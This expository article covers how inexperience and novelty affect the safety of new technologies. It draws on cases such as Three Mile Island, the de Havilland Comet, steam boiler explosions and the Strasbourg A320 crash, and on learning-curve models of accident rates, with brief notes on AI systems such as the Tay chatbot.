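# Novelty, inexperience and the learning curve in operating new technologies safely

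## What does it mean for a technology to be new to the people who run it?

A technology is new to the people who run it when they have not yet seen how it behaves in most of the conditions it will meet. They learn part of what they need from drawings, calculations and tests before the first day of service, and the rest from use, some of it through accidents. Aircraft, nuclear reactors, spacecraft, surgical techniques and bridges all went through this period of learning, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems are going through it now. Engineers, sociologists, doctors and economists have studied how safety changes as experience accumulates, partly to find out which early accidents people could have avoided.

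A machine can be new to everyone, new only to the person operating it, or familiar to everyone but running somewhere it has never run before. These cases call for different remedies.

### Three kinds of newness

When a child builds a go-kart from scrap and rides it down a hill for the first time, nobody knows whether the brake will hold at speed, because nobody has operated this design before. A teacher cannot supply this knowledge because it does not exist yet.

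Engineers met an industrial version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s with adaptive controllers. A simple controller such as a thermostat follows a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive controller keeps estimating the properties of the plant it controls and adjusts itself to match. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how such a controller could run steadily for a long time, burst into oscillation, and then settle down again. While the plant ran steadily, its signals varied too little for the controller to estimate the plant's properties correctly, and the estimates drifted. Once the oscillation started, the signals varied enough for the estimates to recover. The fault appeared only when the controller was running a real plant, so the designers couldn't predict it, and an operator who had never seen it couldn't make sense of it.

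Sometimes the design is proven and only the operator is new, as when a learner drives an ordinary family car. Millions of people know how that car brakes and corners, and an instructor can teach the learner. The same happens in old industries. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow describes American petrochemical plants that gave their riskiest jobs, during maintenance and overhauls, to outside contractors with inexperienced and poorly trained workers. He thinks this was apparently why accidents in those plants were rising.

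Moving a proven design to new conditions or a larger scale also creates ignorance, which is particularly awkward because everyone involved has good reason to feel experienced. For example, a cook who has made the same stew for four people for twenty years might now make it for two hundred. The recipe is sound and the cook is no novice, but a very large pot cools slowly enough for bacteria to multiply in it overnight, and the cook could not have learned that from small pots.

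When nuclear power began in the United States, the power companies took their reactor design from the navy, whose reactors were smaller and did not have to deliver huge outputs continuously for long periods. Perrow judges that the companies scaled the design up to an unsafe level to make electricity more cheaply. Not everyone shares his judgement, but the navy's experience was with a smaller machine doing a different job. People now planning to produce, store and transport hydrogen on a large scale face a similar question. One contributor to a report by Future Fuels CRC, an Australian research centre, doubts the common claim that skills and technology simply transfer from existing industries to emerging ones. The contributor sees existing expertise as a good starting point but argues that people must build new knowledge as well.

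These three kinds of novelty often occur together. A company may launch an untried product, staff it with beginners, and sell it to customers who use it in ways nobody tested. It still helps to distinguish them, because training helps beginners a great deal but doesn't fix flaws in the product.

### Who can be inexperienced

When looking for the cause of an accident, investigators have often started with the operator. Perrow complains that they also stop there, reasoning that if the operator is to blame, the system needs only better operators. His main case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where over half of the reactor's core melted.

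Operators need to know what their instruments indicate, and when to distrust them. At Three Mile Island the readings were correct but misleading. The operators cut back the high-pressure injection of cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and this made the accident worse. Somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident had the insight that kept the rest of the core from melting.

Designers need to know how the parts of a system behave together in service, including when several fail at once. The designers of the Three Mile Island plant had not imagined that pockets of steam could produce misleading readings, or that zirconium in the core could react with water, so the operators' training could hardly have covered these events.

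An organisation needs to know what has already gone wrong, in its own plants and in other people's, and who should take decisions in an emergency. According to Perrow, four failures combined at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. So an organisation, or a whole industry, can have experience of almost every failure in an accident without having seen them happen together.

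Regulators need to know what to look for. In August 1985, about eight months after the disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, another of the company's plants, in West Virginia, had a similar but much smaller chemical release. Federal safety inspectors had visited shortly before and declared the plant very safe. After the release they returned, called it "an accident waiting to happen", and fined the company. Perrow tells the story to show how much hindsight colours an investigation. It also shows that inspectors' judgments of safety are reliable only to the extent that the inspectors know how that kind of plant fails.

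The public needs to know what is nearby, how it could hurt them, and what to do when a warning comes. Perrow lists several conditions that turn an accident into a catastrophe, and one is that people nearby have had no warning and do not know the substance is toxic. Nobody warned the people downstream of the Vaiont dam in Italy, and he counts 3,000 dead. People below the Teton dam in the United States had a few hours' notice, so only a few died. Members of the public also operate some technologies themselves, such as AI chatbots and other consumer products, usually with no training.

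Operators can also lose skills they have gained through experience. Williams and Yampolskiy note that as a system becomes more automated, its operators pay less attention and understand its behaviour less well. Someone who has let a car drive itself for a year may suddenly have to take the wheel with weaker driving skills than they had before.

### Accidents, exposure and the operating envelope

An *accident* is an unintended event that harms people, property or the environment. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The difference may be luck. Perrow mentions a vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb, but it was night, and no cars or trucks were around to ignite it.

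*Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (Carroll, 2004) defines accident precursors as "events that must occur for an accident to happen". In a near miss, some of the precursors have occurred and at least one has not, so near misses can provide information that the accident record lacks. After Bhopal and West Virginia, the US government calculated that the country had seen 17 releases with Bhopal's catastrophic potential in 20 years. None led to a disaster like Bhopal because the other conditions were absent, so a count of catastrophes alone would have missed all 17.

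*Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts accidents. An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the exposure, so five injuries in a thousand scooter rides is a much higher rate than five in a million. The choice of unit matters because a short flight and a long one count equally if the unit is the flight, but not if it is the hour. It is just as important that the accidents and the exposure cover the same people. In the petrochemical case, the industry's safety statistics left out deaths among the contractors' workers, which appeared under another heading, so the plants looked safer than they were.

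*Operating experience* is what people have observed while a technology was in real use. They measure it in units of exposure, such as hours, flights, surgical operations, chatbot sessions, or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). These totals are convenient but a little misleading, because a thousand hours in fair weather count the same as a thousand hours in storms, even though a pilot learns different things from each.

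For that reason, we also need the idea of an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which people have shown that a system works. The cook's envelope covered small pots, and the navy's covered a small reactor with modest demands on it. More use inside the envelope strengthens the evidence about conditions there, but may add none about conditions outside it.

### The learning curve

A *learning curve* shows how performance changes with experience, usually as a line on a graph with experience along the bottom. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described one in 1885, from tests of how well he could memorise lists of nonsense syllables, and the name came into use in 1903. The measure of performance can be anything that changes with practice. Safety studies mostly use the rate of accidents or errors, so a falling line means improvement, whereas a line that measures skill rises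 as people improve.

Early gains are typically large and later ones small, because people find the obvious mistakes first. The shape of this curve matters more than the formulas that describe it. A single person's curve tends to be uneven, with setbacks and plateaus, and it becomes smooth when researchers average over many people or trials.

The phrase "a steep learning curve" commonly means that something is hard to learn. On a graph of performance against practice, however, a steep curve means that performance improves quickly, so a skill that takes years to learn has a shallow one. The popular sense dates from the 1970s and probably comes from picturing the curve as a hill that the learner has to climb. This confusion could do real damage when the curve shows accident rates, because a steep fall means that passengers are quickly becoming safer.

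Learning curves also differ between individuals, industries and designs. Every new driver starts at the beginning, however long the car has been on the market. An industry can keep learning from one generation of staff to the next if staff record the lessons and their successors read them. Operators of an untried design can draw on earlier experience only to the extent that the design resembles its predecessors.

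### Complexity and coupling

Some accidents have causes other than inexperience, and Perrow uses two terms to describe the main rival explanation. A system is *complex* in his sense when failures in different parts can interact in ways its designers did not anticipate and its operators cannot readily understand. It is *tightly coupled* when its steps follow one another in a fixed order and without delay, leaving so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

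Complexity and tight coupling can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, since its failures are easy to understand but may be impossible to stop. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, hospitals are the only health care organisations that would count as tightly coupled, although many others are complex.

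Newness is also distinct from complexity. Perrow points out that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine that preceded it. But the two overlap, because a process that looks complex to an inexperienced operator can come to look simple with time. Williams and Yampolskiy concede that the complexity rating is therefore ultimately subjective. People disagree about how much of the danger in a new technology comes from its newness and how much from its complexity.

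### The knowledge gap

A technology can be more or less new to the people who run it, and how much that matters depends on what the technology can do. Williams and Yampolskiy combine these two factors for AI systems in the *knowledge gap*, which they define as the difference between how well people understand a technology and the scale at which they use it. A poorly understood prototype need not have a large gap while it stays in a laboratory, but it would have one if it were put into general service. A mature technology has no gap as long as properly trained people operate it, so the definition covers inexperienced operators as well as untried designs. The gap can also widen as a technology is used on a larger scale, even if the technology itself doesn't change.

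Williams and Yampolskiy then combine the knowledge gap with *energy level*, the amount of energy that a system has available or produces. Energy level is low for household appliances and computers, medium for transport and mining, and high for space travel and nuclear power. The combination gives a rough estimate of how bad an accident could be and how far from the machine it could harm people. They adapted the grid below from a 2009 article on theories of accidents by Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia.

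| Energy level | Low knowledge gap | Medium knowledge gap | High knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High damage, reaching bystanders | High damage, reaching bystanders | Catastrophic damage, reaching future generations |
| Medium | Medium damage, reaching bystanders | Medium damage, reaching bystanders | High damage, reaching future generations |
| Low | Low damage, reaching users and other staff | Low damage, reaching users and other staff | Medium damage, reaching future generations |

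A robot vacuum cleaner has a low energy level because it runs on a battery. Williams and Yampolskiy rate its knowledge gap as low because its maker wrote the software from well-understood principles, and vacuum cleaners and wheeled robots are both mature technologies. The robot therefore belongs in the bottom left cell.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, also has a low energy level because it produced only text. Its knowledge gap was medium, since companies had released a chatbot to a large audience only a few times before. That moves it one cell to the right, where the predicted damage is the same. Users manipulated Tay into producing hate speech, and Microsoft took it offline permanently.

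The two placements show a limit of the grid. The low and medium columns are identical in every row, so only a high knowledge gap changes the estimate, yet Williams and Yampolskiy give no measurement for telling medium from high. Energy is also a poor guide to harm that consists of words. Their separate rating for coupling and complexity does reflect such harm, and it gives Tay the worst grade, catastrophic, because exchanges on a social network are highly complex and tightly coupled. The energy scale works better for software that controls machinery, because the analyst rates each thing the software controls, so a program that runs a chemical plant takes on the plant's energy level.

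The ratings also go out of date. Companies have since gained much more operating experience by releasing chatbots to far more people than Tay ever reached. Because both experience and scale have grown, it isn't obvious whether the gap between them has widened or narrowed.

Williams and Yampolskiy were slightly wrong even about the easy case, the robot vacuum cleaner. They had estimated that somebody who controlled its movements could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, and had considered overturned furniture, a fall down the stairs and the danger to very small pets. In a footnote, they report that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of a person asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, and that this was more harm than they had expected such a machine could do.

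## Why do designers and users fail to foresee how a new technology behaves?

Williams and Yampolskiy underestimated the robot vacuum cleaner because their list of things it might run into did not include a person asleep on the floor. Designers of much larger machines make similar omissions. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that a system may be capable of more behaviours than people assume. Designers plan tests, safety devices and training around the behaviours they have imagined, so any other behaviour is likely to be missing from all three.

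### Tests that sample only part of the operating envelope

A long, successful test can miss a fault. Some adaptive controllers, for example, ran steadily and then suddenly began to oscillate.

Suppose a plant's next output is *a* times its current output plus *b* times the controller's input, where the true values are *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. If the input stays at 1, the output settles at 2. The controller has to estimate *a* and *b* from its readings, but steady readings fit other pairs of values equally well. For example, *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.4 also give 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2. Small measurement errors can therefore shift the estimates from the true pair to the false one while the plant runs perfectly.

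Suppose the controller always picks the input that it estimates will return the output to 2 in one step. A disturbance raises the output to 2.1. Using the false pair, the controller picks an input of 0.8, and the real plant responds with an output of 1.85. The error has changed direction and grown from 0.1 to 0.15, and it will grow by another 50% with each further step. The output swings more and more widely until the readings vary enough that only the true pair fits them. The estimates then recover and the oscillation stops.

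An engineer who watched this plant run steadily for a month would have recorded a success. Another month under the same conditions would have given the estimates more time to drift without revealing the error. A better test would have disturbed the plant on purpose. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a similar result from AI research, in which Uesato and colleagues trained a software agent against disturbances chosen to defeat it and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have caused.

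### A test that supported a false theory

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner, failed for a different reason. It flew so high that its cabin had to hold air at much greater pressure than the air outside, so the metal skin stretched and relaxed on every flight. Repeated loading can make small cracks grow in metal until it breaks, even if no single load would break it. Engineers call this *fatigue* and had known about it since the nineteenth century, when it broke railway axles.

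De Havilland's engineers believed that a cabin strong enough to hold twice its working pressure would not fail from fatigue during its service life. They tested this on a section of cabin, which survived about 18,000 applications of pressure, many more than they expected an aircraft to undergo.

In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped flying its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes to deal with fire and other suspected causes. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet, which had made some 900 flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21. Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. After the equivalent of 3,057 flights, the cabin burst from a crack at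 the corner of an opening in its wall.

De Havilland's test section had lasted so much longer because the company had already used it for a strength test at twice the working pressure. That overload slightly stretched the metal around the corners of the windows and left it compressed once the pressure was released, which slowed the growth of cracks. The Comets in service had never undergone such an overload. De Havilland had tested the right condition thousands of times, but its engineers did not know enough about fatigue to realize that the strength test had made the section last longer than the aircraft would.

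### Steam boilers and the science that came later

Engineers used high-pressure steam for about half a century before scientists understood it well. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on system safety, describes this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, an essay from the early 1990s reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt's engines ran at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

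Watt had foreseen the danger in general terms, but engineers did not understand how it arose. Although they quickly learned how steam behaved in the engine's cylinder, they knew little about how pressure built up in the boiler, the part that exploded, or how corrosion weakened it. They fitted safety valves to release the pressure, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt if the boiler grew too hot. The number of explosions kept rising. Leveson explains that the devices failed partly because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and would not until well after the middle of the century.

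The designers also wrongly assumed that owners and operators would be careful and competent. Many operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

The explosions eventually led to advances in the science. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied them for six years, with the US government's first grant for technological research, and showed that popular theories about their causes were wrong.

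Leveson thought software engineering was in a similar position. Computer hardware had improved very quickly, but the methods for building reliable software had not. Engineers were inventing new tools faster than they were checking whether the old ones worked. Her example of the danger was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers left out the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines and relied on software checks instead. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, and the company later added hardware safety devices.

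Leveson recommended keeping designs simple and adding complexity only as fast as experience allowed. The Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had written a reactor shutdown system in about 6,000 lines of very plain code, which engineers could analyse mathematically as well as test. The system planned for the Sizewell B reactor in England had 100,000 lines, and she judged that nobody could verify it with the best methods of the time. Simpler designs reduce the number of behaviours that designers have to imagine, but they would not have exposed an unknown physical effect such as the one that misled de Havilland.

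### Users who rely on an old mental model

Users also have difficulty because they rarely come to a new machine without expectations. They predict what it will do from a *mental model*, a working idea of how a machine behaves. People carry over models they built on older equipment, and those with more experience carry over more.

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet per minute, when the approach called for about 800.

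Pilots could set the A320's autopilot to descend at a chosen vertical speed, in feet per minute, or at a chosen angle, in degrees. Pilots of older airliners were used to setting a vertical speed. One knob set both values, one small window displayed both, and a button switched between them. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account of the crash, *Airbus A320-111*, an angle of 3.3 degrees appeared in the window as "-3.3" and a speed of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33". The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees while preparing for the approach.

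The French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but they thought it quite probable that the crew had confused the two modes or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the equipment had failed. The captain had flown 8,806 hours, but only 162 of them on the A320, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists 61 hours on the type for the co-pilot.

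In its *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission concluded that a crew glancing at the displays could form "a wrong mental picture of the state of the automatic devices". The active mode appeared only in small letters and numbers, which a pilot had to look at directly and decode. The screens also clearly mapped the aircraft's horizontal position but had no matching picture of its height above the ground, and this crew had concentrated on the horizontal path.

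Inexperience with the A320 can only be part of the explanation. The two pilots had never flown together, hardly spoke, and left out several of the calls pilots use to check each other. The aircraft had no system to warn them they were approaching the ground, because Air Inter had tried early versions in the 1970s and found they gave too many false alarms.

The cockpit had also passed certification. The authorities had made a particular effort to evaluate how crews would use it, in flight and in simulated operations, but had not recognised that its displays could contribute to an accident like this one. The Commission therefore recommended studying how manufacturers could get better information about what users would probably do with a new design. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993) shows that within a month of the crash the French aviation authority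 was warning airlines about the two modes. Updated displays show a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-3300", which is unlikely to be mistaken for an angle.

In *Automation Surprises* (1997), Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings describe how automated systems surprise their operators by doing something unexpected or by not doing something the operators were counting on. The operator believes the system is set up to do one thing while it is doing another. Causes include gaps in the operator's understanding of how the system works and poor feedback, especially when the system can change mode without an immediate command. Pilots can manage most flights with a few familiar modes, so they may fly for a long time without learning how the other modes behave.

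### How much does an unfamiliar vehicle raise the risk?

One crash cannot show how much of the danger comes from unfamiliarity. Car accidents are better evidence because there are so many to count. In *Vehicle Familiarity and Safety*, a study for the US road safety agency, Perel (1983) suggested that an experienced driver might in one respect find a strange car harder to drive than a beginner would, because in an emergency the experienced driver falls back on habits that suited the old car. In one experiment, people trying an unfamiliar car took a median of 29 seconds to sound a horn built into the rim of the steering wheel, but 0.62 seconds if the horn was at the wheel's centre.

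Perel combined data from a university team's investigation of crashes in one Indiana county, a national sample of crashes in 1979 and 1980, and a 1977 survey that asked 24,466 households how far they had driven their cars since acquiring them. He used the survey to estimate how common unfamiliar cars were on the road. The percentages in the table are cumulative.

| Distance driven in the vehicle | Household cars | Drivers in Indiana crashes | Drivers in crashes nationwide |
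|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 150 miles | 1.5% | 5% | 9–10% |
| Up to about 500 miles | 5.3% | 12% | 16–17% |
| Up to about 1,000 miles | 11.0% | 17% | 21–24% |
| Up to about 5,000 miles | 39.1% | 38% | 39–43% |

Drivers with less than 500 miles in their vehicle appeared in crashes two to three times as often as expected from the survey. By 5,000 miles, the crash and survey percentages were nearly equal. Most of these low-mileage drivers were not new to driving. In the Indiana data, 34% of the drivers had used the vehicle for less than six months, but only about 2% had been driving for less than six months.

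The comparison probably exaggerates the risk. When someone borrows a friend's car, the crash data count the driver as new to it, but the household survey counts the car as familiar because its owner has driven it for years. Perel recognised that the survey might understate how often people drove unfamiliar cars. In the national sample, about a third of the drivers also had no recorded mileage for the vehicle.

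An earlier study that Perel reviewed made a fairer comparison by using ordinary drivers stopped at roadblocks in the area where the crashes had happened. About 20% of the drivers in crashes had used their vehicle for less than a month, compared with 14% of those at the roadblocks, which is a real but much smaller difference. A study of motorcyclists that also sampled passing riders found no clear extra risk from an unfamiliar machine after adjusting for riders' total experience, although most of the passing riders' data were missing.

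In *Vehicle Familiarity and Relative Risk of Fatal Crash Involvement*, Tefft, Benson and Horrey studied 231,056 drivers in fatal American crashes between 2008 and 2017. They compared drivers whose actions had contributed to a crash with drivers who had done nothing wrong, assuming that the blameless drivers were a fair sample of everyone on the road. After adjusting for age, driving record, road conditions and other factors, they found that the odds of being responsible were 1.15 times as high for drivers of borrowed vehicles as for owners, and 1.20 times as high for drivers of rental vehicles. When they included only crashes between one responsible and one blameless driver, both figures fell to 1.11, and the rental figure was too uncertain to rule out the possibility of no difference.

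Ownership is a crude measure of familiarity, since some people borrow the same car every week. Drivers of borrowed vehicles were also more likely to have been speeding or driving recklessly, which suggests that some of them took less care with somebody else's car. Drivers of company and government vehicles don't own them either, yet they had lower odds of responsibility than owners did.

People may also compensate for unfamiliarity. *Stopping Performance in Familiar and Unfamiliar Vehicles* reports that drivers braked sooner at a yellow light in an unfamiliar van than in their own vehicle, perhaps because they were more alert. In another experiment, which Perel describes, drivers who knew the vehicle and drivers who did not failed about equally often on a course of manoeuvres, but those who did not know it did worse on a wet surface. An unfamiliar car probably raises the risk modestly for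 most drivers, with the greatest effect when they have to react quickly.

### Did anyone know beforehand?

The British sociologist Barry Turner doubted that most disasters are surprises. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), he argued that they are failures of foresight, in which warning signs build up unnoticed or misunderstood during what he called an *incubation period*. Somebody usually has part of the information needed to prevent the disaster, but it does not reach the people who could act on it, or those people explain it away. Kroll and colleagues take a similar view of disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They think people knew of the hazards but did not act because of social, political and economic pressures.

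Boiler explosions fit this account well. Watt warned of them before they became common, and they kept killing people in the United States long after engineers had learned how to prevent them. Leveson reports that they killed 383 people there in 1905 but only 14 in Britain, where authorities enforced higher standards. American ignorance of boilers can hardly explain that difference.

The Strasbourg crash partly fits this pattern. After it, people reported so many earlier incidents that examining them took up much of the investigators' time, and the Commission noted that the usual reporting channels always tend to understate how often something goes wrong. Seven weeks before he died, the captain had reported that another A320 had descended at 5,000 feet per minute without his intending it. The airline and the manufacturer investigated but could not explain it. His report looks like a warning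 only in hindsight, because at the time the descent had several possible causes, including wind and his own use of the airbrakes.

The Comet and the adaptive controllers are harder for Turner to explain. De Havilland's engineers had investigated fatigue, and the result reassured them. Like them, the designers of the controllers had no warning to ignore.

Perrow argues that complexity and tight coupling matter more than immaturity. The Strasbourg crash fits this explanation, since it apparently took an ambiguous display, a silent crew, a late change of approach and a missing alarm, and a crew might have survived any one of them. The oscillating controllers also fit, because the fault lay in how the estimates, the controller and the plant affected one another. The explanation fits less well for boilers and the walls of pressurised cabins, which are fairly simple. A single crack could destroy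 a Comet without any baffling chain of failures.

Perrow also conceded that people can come to understand a baffling interaction through experience. Once engineers had worked out why adaptive controllers oscillated, they could design controllers to prevent it, although the more elaborate controllers had new problems. If people can learn to understand such interactions, then some of what looks like complexity is inexperience. Perrow's theory is strongest for systems with so many possible interactions that nobody could encounter more than a few of them in a career.

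John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers come to trust aircraft, offers an explanation that fits the Comet better. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011) he defines an *epistemic accident* as one that happens because an engineering belief proves false, even though people had good reasons to hold it. Engineers can never test a machine in exactly the conditions it will meet in service, so they must judge how closely their tests resemble those conditions, and a careful judgement can still be wrong. An epistemic accident can therefore happen without anyone ignoring a warning, unlike Turner's disasters, and it can happen in a simple system, unlike Perrow's accidents.

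It is hard to decide which beliefs were reasonable, because people judge them after the accident, when they already know which assumption failed. A critic could say, for example, that de Havilland should never have used the same piece of cabin for both tests. A sympathetic investigator might therefore call an accident epistemic when a stern one might call it negligent.

### What should happen as a technology ages?

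These explanations lead to different expectations about whether a new technology will become safer. If Turner is right, age alone does not make it safer. A disaster forces people to revise their beliefs and precautions, and then a new incubation period can begin. Accident researchers who developed this idea added that a good safety record can increase the danger. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise their work, success encourages complacency, and everyday practice slowly moves away from the written procedures until an emergency exposes the gap.

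In Perrow's theory, a system remains dangerous as long as it is complex and tightly coupled. Investigators can learn why one combination of failures caused an accident, but that combination is unlikely to recur, so learning this does little to prevent the next accident. After Three Mile Island, Perrow argued that nuclear power had not yet operated long enough to show what accidents it could produce. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum has observed that almost all serious nuclear accidents involved what was then the newest technology, which points more towards immaturity as the cause. However, there have been few such accidents, so the pattern is weak evidence against Perrow.

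Downer expects epistemic accidents to be most common in highly innovative designs. Each one exposes a false belief that engineers can correct, so these accidents should become rarer while a design stays much the same and more common again when it changes substantially. Even a stable design can fail unexpectedly, because old machines operate in conditions that new ones have not reached. Downer's main example is a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing's engineers had believed that cracks in the skin would open a small flap that released the pressure safely, but many tiny fatigue cracks joined up instead. The 737 model had been in service for twenty years, and this aircraft had made nearly 90,000 flights.

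## Do accidents fall as experience grows, and how fast?

Accident rates often fall as people gain experience with a technology, partly because engineers remove faults as they find them. Campbell and Ott (1979), in *Statistical Evaluation of Major Human Errors*, treated a new design as a collection of hidden mistakes, each of which could cause an accident. In their model, engineers find the mistake after each accident and change the design so that the same accident cannot happen again. The mistakes that cause accidents most often tend to show up first, so the early corrections reduce the accident rate most.

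Engineers use three main formulas to describe how accidents fall as experience grows. In all three, the fall is steep at first and then levels off, but the formulas give very different forecasts for a technology that people use more every year.

### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that whenever the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed to build a new one fell by 20%. His formula is

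y = a·x^(−b)

Here *x* is cumulative experience and *y* is the quantity that improves. For Wright, *x* was the number of aircraft built so far and *y* was the hours of labour per aircraft. The constant *a* is the value of *y* for the first aircraft, and the exponent *b* sets the speed of learning. Doubling *x* multiplies *y* by 2^(−b), however large *x* already is. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling multiplies *y* by 0.8, so engineers call this an "80% curve". The percentage is the share of *y* that remains after each doubling, so a 90% curve means slower learning. The 80% curve is also called the "Minus One-third Curve", as in RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*, because *b* is close to one third.

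Suppose the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours to build. On an 80% curve, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Doubling output from one aircraft to two cuts the time to build the latest aircraft by 20,000 hours, but doubling it from 500 to 1,000 cuts that time by less than 3,000.

Wright measured labour, and accidents need not behave in the same way. The closest evidence about failures comes from engineers who test new equipment.

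### The Duane model

In 1964 J. T. Duane examined test programmes for complicated aircraft accessories. Engineers ran each device until it failed, worked out why, improved the design and ran it again. Duane found that the total number of failures followed a simple pattern:

N(T) = a·T^(1−β)

*T* is the total time on test, *N(T)* is the expected number of failures up to that time, and *a* is a scale constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly reliability grows. If *β* is zero, failures occur at a constant rate. If it is between zero and one, the failure rate at time *T* is a(1−β)·T^(−β), which has the same form as Wright's law with *β* in place of *b*.

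NIST's *Duane plots*, a page in the US standards agency's engineering handbook, includes a test of about 1,500 hours with eight failures, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. Dividing the total time by the number of failures gives an average of 187 hours between them. However, that average includes the bad early weeks. The value of *β* for this test is 0.437, and the model estimates the average time between failures at the end of the test as

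T / (r(1−β)) = 1,500 / (8 × 0.563) = 333 hours

where *r* is the number of failures. The device was therefore performing nearly twice as well by the end as its whole record suggested. The same can happen with accident statistics that go back to the first day of service.

NIST's rule of thumb is that *β* lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in nearly all such tests, so the failure rate falls by about 19% to 34% with each doubling of test time. A value near 0.3 indicates that the test is barely effective, perhaps because the team is inexperienced or does not understand many of the ways the device can fail. A 20% fall per doubling is therefore slow by the standards of engineers who deliberately look for faults.

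The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of how the US military uses reliability growth models, raises several doubts about them. Reliability growth applies only to the conditions of the test. If engineers fix the faults that appear in the cold and then move the system into the heat, it may fail more often than before, even though it has fewer faults. Duane's curve also improves smoothly during the test, whereas a real design improves in steps when somebody changes it. The review panel did not support using such models to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it thought would probably show that they could not predict beyond the very near future.

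### Duffey and Saull's minimum rate

On Wright's and Duane's curves the rate keeps falling towards zero. Romney Duffey of Atomic Energy of Canada and John Saull of the International Federation of Airworthiness argue instead that people will always make some mistakes, so the rate must level off. They assume that people learn from their mistakes, and therefore learn fastest when they are making the most. Duffey (2007) writes this as an equation for how the rate *r* changes with experience *E*:

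dr/dE = −k(r − r_min)

The solution is

rate(E) = r_min + (r_0 − r_min)·e^(−kE)

where *r_0* is the rate at the start, *r_min* is the lowest rate people can reach, *k* is the speed of learning and *e* is about 2.718. The gap between the current rate and the minimum halves each time people gain another 0.69/*k* units of experience. On Wright's curve, by contrast, people need twice as much new experience for each successive fall of the same percentage.

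Duffey and Saull then collected published accident records to test the formula. Duffey (2009) lists American coal mining deaths from 1938 to 1998, rocket launches from 1962 to 2005, oil spills, train derailments, near misses between airliners, heart operations on infants in Britain and the interception of German V1 flying bombs in 1944. The longest records cover shipping losses back to 1800 and deaths from lung disease back to 1840. Duffey and Saull counted experience in whatever unit suited the activity, such as flights, tonnes of oil shipped or years that ships had spent afloat. They believe the usual tables of accidents by calendar year hide the effect of learning.

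In *Errors in technological systems*, Duffey and Saull (2003) rescaled all these records to fit on one graph. Experience ran from zero to one, and the gap between the accident rate and its minimum began at one. A value of about 3 for *k* fitted the combined data best, so 95% of the gap had closed by the end of the scale. They estimated the minimum rate at roughly one accident or error per 200,000 hours of experience across many different activities, and concluded that all their data followed universal learning curves.

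### Two centuries of shipwrecks

Their work on shipping shows how they reached this conclusion. Duffey and Saull (2009), in *Managing and Predicting Maritime and Offshore Risk*, studied the world's ships of more than 500 tonnes between 1972 and 1998. About 30,000 were afloat at any time, and about 3,000 sank or were otherwise lost. The fitted curve was

losses per 1,000 ship-years = 0.95 + 7·e^(−E/600)

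with *E* in thousands of ship-years since the record began. The rate on this curve starts at 7.95 and falls to about 3.5 after 600,000 ship-years. The actual rate at the end of the period was still nearly 2, so nobody had yet observed the minimum of 0.95.

They also took a sample of 510 American ships lost between 1800 and 1971, leaving out losses in war, and fitted

losses per ship-year = 0.08 + 0.84·e^(−E/213)

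with *E* in single ship-years. This looks like a fall of more than 90%, but the record includes only ships that sank, because nobody knew how many others were afloat. In the part of the data that Duffey and Saull print, for 1850 to 1860, three ships sank at the age of 19. Together they had spent 57 years afloat, so their loss rate was 3/57, or 1/19. One ship sank at the age of 34, which gives a rate of 1/34. Every row with a loss works out as one divided by the ships' age when they sank.

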